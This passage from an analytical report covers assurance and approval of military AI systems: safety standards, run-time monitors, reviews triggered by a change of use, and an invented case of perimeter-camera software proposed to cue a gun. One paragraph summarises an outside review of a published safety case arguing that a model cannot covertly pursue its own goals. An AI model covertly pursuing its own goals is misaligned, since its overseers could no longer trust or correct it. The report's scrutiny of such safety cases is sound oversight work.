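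One of the smaller claims about the drone might be that it reports at least 95 percent of roadblocks on rural roads in daylight, with test runs as evidence. The program also needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, in this case a reason to think the test roads resemble the roads convoys will use. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weak point for agentic AI, because a program can have sensible claims and plenty of test data without anyone examining the inference between them. That can happen with simpler software too.

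*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a stricter way to build such a case. Each step should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. Whoever writes the case must also check whether the evidence supports each claim better than it supports counterclaims. A good counterclaim for the drone is that the software learned to find orange barrels rather than roadblocks, because testers built every roadblock from the same barrels.

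Kapusta and colleagues also want to combine separate reviews. In one of their examples, a security team checks a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. Separate offices can miss a change of use in the same way.

The framework doesn't set acceptable levels of performance or risk, assign roles, or prescribe test methods. This makes it easy to adapt to different programs, but a program under pressure could set itself lenient criteria and meet them all.

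The most serious objection to assurance cases is that they can become advocacy, because the people who write them usually want the system approved. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses this problem in safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. It uses the established term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and cites the critic Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The paper's answer is that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, starting early in development when the design can still change. This seems right, but a program that starts its case a month before the fielding decision will get little of that benefit.

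Outside reviewers can catch some of the advocacy in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined a published case in which Google's AI laboratory argued that one of its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found that the main claim was much broader than the risk the case addressed, and they had to define "severe harm" because the case did not. They also rejected a premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

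This was a civilian case, but a military assessor should also expect to find broad claims with undefined terms. The review took each person about a day a week for three months, which is little work compared with most weapons programs. It was possible only because the laboratory had published its case, and the reviewers still couldn't tell whether anyone had used that case to decide on the model's release. A military assessor would need clearance, access to the raw test data and an employer other than the program manager, and the Pentagon has just cut the office that might have supplied such people.

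### Matching the work to the software's control

Under MIL-STD-882E, a program decides how much work a piece of software needs based on the severity of the possible accident and the degree of control the software has. The standard doesn't start from the software's failure rate, on the grounds that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data.

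*MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing (Smith, 2012), sets out the method in four steps. The program identifies a hazard, such as a gun turning towards a guard tower. It decides which of five control categories describes the software's part in that hazard. It combines the category with the hazard's severity to find the required tasks, known as the level of rigor. Then it checks whether the tasks were completed and reassesses the risk.

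| Control category | What the software does | Tasks if an error could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance of safe intervention | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information that demands immediate action | Same as category 1 |
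| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete the command, and has independent backups | Same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who doesn't have to act to avoid an accident | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and gives no safety information | None |

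The standard and the weapons directive define "semi-autonomous" differently, so an assessor should always check which meaning a document uses. The directive's definition depends on who selects the target, while the standard's depends on whether something independent can stop an accident in time.

A program can skip the tasks, but for the most critical software it must then record a high risk. The program manager must document a decision either to pay for the unfinished work or to ask for formal acceptance of that risk. The designated authority must accept known risks before anyone is exposed to them, and a representative of the users must concur if the risk is serious or high. An assessor can therefore ask who made these decisions and when.

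The standard also covers changed uses better than most of the acquisition process does. After fielding, the program office must consider changes in users and missions, and it needs procedures to ensure its risk managers learn of them. When older software joins a larger group of connected systems, the program should reassess the software's control category.

The method fits learned software less well. A neural network's code can be short and correct while its behavior depends on millions of numbers learned from data, so analyzing the code reveals little about what the network will do. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936 that machine learning often breaks the link between a requirement and the part of the software that meets it. It therefore requires developers to show that the training method and the data together meet the requirement's intent. An American contract could ask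 for the same evidence instead of a code review.

Programs can also be too optimistic when choosing a category. A program can describe targeting software as merely "influential" because the operator is free to ignore it, so an assessor should ask how often operators actually ignore the software.

These details come from the standard's 2012 text. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a version amended in September 2023 as current. According to slides from the defense industry association NDIA, a Pentagon working group has been considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt civilian standards. A contract should therefore state which version it uses.

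### Making software stop at its limits

A written limit alone has no effect if the operator forgets it. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program worked on run-time monitors that can enforce such limits. The program's goal was "continual assurance". *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), defines this as provisional assurance at design time that teams monitor and update once the system is in use.

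DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports results from the first 18 months. While a small test aircraft was taxiing, its safety software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Another team's monitor measured how far an Army off-road vehicle was departing from a mathematical model that the team had proved safe by computer. A third team worked on an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map.

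These were early demonstrations. DARPA doesn't report how often the monitors missed an obstacle or triggered an unnecessary stop. The program manager said important work remained before deployment, including covering more hazards and handling changed environments better.

The idea is useful for declared uses because it can let the system itself enforce a limit. If the convoy drone's approval covers only daylight, the software can stop labeling objects when the light fades. The program could also block truck labels from reaching a fire-control network. A soldier could still read the coordinates over the radio, so this would prevent only the easiest way of using the drone for targeting.

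The safe fallback also depends on the use. Stopping is a good response for an aircraft on a taxiway, but a gun that stops responding during an attack may leave a base undefended. A program that connects old software to a weapon therefore has to choose the fallback again.

### Keeping an approval current

Britain's JSP 936 has stronger rules on changes of use than anything the Pentagon applies to decision-support software. Officials must repeat their ethical risk assessment whenever material changes in a project's scope or outputs suggest that its risk has changed. If the context of use changes, they must also re-examine how people exercise control and who is accountable. The American directive's clause on modified weapons does not address the human role and covers only weapons that have had a senior review.

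At a handover, Britain also requires the receiving organization's Responsible AI Senior Officer to understand and accept the risk. It gives special attention to uses of AI in "kinetic effects", which include weapons fire, and refers the riskiest cases to a top civil servant or ministers. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, officials must take it out of use until they have reviewed it.

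Some of these requirements are weaker than they look, and the ministry itself calls the directive an "aiming point". Officials set the level of approval by the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A gunner who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes would count as a working safeguard, even if nobody had tested whether gunners catch them. The directive recommends independent ethics assurance but doesn't require it, and the recommendation covers only large or risky projects and teams that regularly produce AI. Repurposed software needs this kind of rule most, but older AI that someone is repurposing has to meet the directive only as far as possible, with a risk assessment for the rest.

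Kapusta and colleagues propose that programs reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes to it, and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. Their list omits a change of use, even though a system's assurance no longer holds outside its scope. It would be safer to add this trigger in words a busy sergeant can apply. For example, "any use of the output to aim a weapon" is clearer than "any substantial change in mission," which people could argue about. The list should also be short, because a unit that sets off a review every week will stop reporting.

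Work on safety cases from 2026 suggests a few more triggers. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a supplier may update a language model in ways the system's owner can't control. A contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of every update and keep the old version available until someone has tested the new one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a case state how long it remains valid and what observed behavior would invalidate it. Richard and colleagues propose expiry conditions and an assigned owner for whatever uncertainty testing can't remove, so officials would have to keep revisiting the decision to field a system.

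Someone also has to maintain the assurance case. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a document that should last from the start of development until the system is retired, and mention an old complaint about "shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens after approval. Lee and colleagues suggest that a builder update the case, a validator from outside the developer's organization check it, and a registry keep each approved version. A registry would be especially useful in defense, where a new owner often can't find the original record. The proposal is untested on weapons, and the paper's case study is a system for evaluating government tenders.

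Monitoring also needs a way for people to report problems. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's alert, describes a proposed program through which military and contractor personnel would report AI incidents, including cases where a system operates "outside approved guardrails". Such reports could reveal a change in use, but only if the guardrails cover use as well as performance.

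Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would require that operators keep a way to deactivate AI that shows unintended or illegal behavior. A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An off switch is necessary, but it only lets one operator stop one machine. The approval should therefore also name who can withdraw it, which would stop the use everywhere. Preferably, this would be someone who isn't responsible for the delivery schedule.

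### A surveillance classifier asked to cue a gun

Suppose an overseas base buys software that labels moving objects in video from its perimeter cameras. Two years later, small drones begin to appear over the fence, roughly one a week, and the base commander asks to connect the software to a remotely operated gun. This example and its numbers are invented.

| Heading | Original record | Proposed change |
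|---|---|---|
| Function | Label moving objects as person, vehicle, animal or drone, and alert a guard | Turn the gun towards any object labeled as a drone |
| Operating conditions | Twelve fixed cameras at one base, in clear weather, out to 800 meters | Same cameras and range, in any weather |
| Targets or people affected | Anyone near the fence, including drivers on a public road | Also friendly drones, and anyone the gun points at or whom stray rounds could reach |
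| Human role | Guard checks live video and has about two minutes to decide whether to send a patrol | Gunner looks through the gunsight and has about eight seconds to fire or reject |
| Consequence of error | Wasted patrol or missed intruder | Death of a bystander, loss of a friendly drone, or a missed attack |

The original record also required a new review if the output was used in any way to aim a weapon, if a person had less than 30 seconds to check an alert, if the software or cameras changed in any way, or if there were more than five false alarms a day for a week. The proposal meets the first two conditions. The software and cameras are the same, so an office that tracked only software versions would not have noticed that a new review was needed.

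The software's category under MIL-STD-882E changes as well. The program had called the software influential and judged that the worst likely accident was a minor injury on a needless patrol. Together, those judgments required only safety-specific testing, though an assessor could have disputed them even then because the patrols carry rifles. Now the software would move a loaded gun, and an error could kill. With the gunner's eight seconds as the main safeguard, the software belongs in category 2 at best and needs the full set of tasks. Adding a separate radar to confirm each drone, and other independent safeguards, could support an argument for category 3.

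The detection results from the original trial still count as evidence. The trial used 5,000 recorded objects, 60 of them drones. The software found 57 of the drones and wrongly labeled 25 of the other 4,940 objects as drones. Most of those 25 were birds. The measurements of camera reliability and alert delay also still apply in clear weather. If the program kept the video, someone can check what was behind each object, which nobody had a reason to record when the only response was a patrol.

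The detection results are weaker than they look, because with three misses in 60, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12 percent, by the kind of bound used for the convoy drone. The false alarms matter more. If the cameras see 400 moving objects a day, the software will mislabel about two of them as drones, or 14 a week. A guard can easily glance at two birds a day, but the gun would turn about 15 times a week, and about 14 of those times it would turn towards something harmless.

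Testers flew all 60 drones themselves. The software has no label for a friendly drone, so the gun would turn towards the base's own drones. The guards' good record with alerts doesn't show how well they would handle the gun, because they had two minutes to respond to an alert and no weapon to fire.

The base can start the new tests with the gun locked and unloaded. For 30 days, the software records each time it would have turned the gun. This should produce about 60 false cues, at little risk, and show what was in the line of fire. The 30 days would include only about four real drones, so testers would have to fly more, in dust, at dusk and among birds, and include some friendly drones and decoys.

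Gunners then need their own trial on a simulator, with part of it held at the end of a night shift. They would see a mix of real and false cues and have eight seconds for each. If they rejected 300 varied false cues without firing once, that would support a claim that they fire on fewer than about 1 percent of false cues. At 14 false cues a week, even a 1 percent rate would mean a wrong shot about every seven weeks, so the program would also have to reduce the number of false cues.

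Engineers should fit mechanical stops that keep the gun from pointing at the road or the guard towers, and test what the gun does if it loses its link to the cameras. The service's lawyers need to decide whether connecting the gun to the cameras counts as a modification that reopens its legal review. A senior review isn't required while the gunner selects each target, but it would be if the gun could fire on the software's label alone.

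Approval would be reasonable if the locked-gun trial, the gunner trial and the tests of the stops all met limits the program had set beforehand, and an outside assessor had checked the results. The approval would create a second declared use and leave the guards' use unchanged. It would name the official who accepted the risk and apply to one software version, one gun type and one base. Giving the gunner less than eight seconds would trigger another review.

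Under a limited approval, the alert appears on the gunner's screen, but the software doesn't move the gun. The gunner aims by hand, only in clear weather and over empty ground, after the base has landed its own drones. The approval ends after 60 days unless someone renews it, and ends at once if a gunner fires at anything other than a hostile drone. The locked-gun recording continues, so the base collects the evidence it needs for a wider approval.

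**Refusal** would be right if people live beyond the fence within range of the gun, or if gunners in the simulator fired at friendly drones. The refusal should state what evidence would change the answer. It should also compare the proposal with what the base does now, because soldiers who spot drones by eye and shoot at them with rifles may endanger more people than the proposed system would.

The evidence on file doesn't justify full approval. If the drones have only been watching the base, the commander can wait for the 30-day trial and the gunner tests. If they have started to drop explosives, approval with limits is better, because the software would give a gunner useful warning without controlling where the gun points.

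### When the need is urgent

The commander could fairly object that drones are attacking now and the paperwork will come too late to prevent casualties. Part of the answer is that requirements should grow with the consequences of error. The guards' use needed only safety-specific testing. Kapusta and colleagues also argue that clear requirements speed programs up, because separate offices stop asking for slightly different versions of the same report. That is plausible, but they give no measurements, and they acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the framework.

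One weakness of scaling requirements this way is that the program usually makes the first judgment of how bad an error could be. An office in a hurry can understate the severity in one optimistic sentence, describing a possible death as a possible injury. An outside assessor with little time should check that sentence first.

A time-limited approval like the 60-day one lets a unit use the system in a real emergency while the evidence is still thin, and sets a date when an official must address the missing evidence. By then the gunners rely on the alerts, the drones are still coming, and the official will find it much easier to renew the approval than to explain why the base lost its warning system. Requiring new evidence and a more senior official's signature for each renewal would make automatic renewal harder. In a long war, officials would probably still sign, but they would have more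 test results each time.
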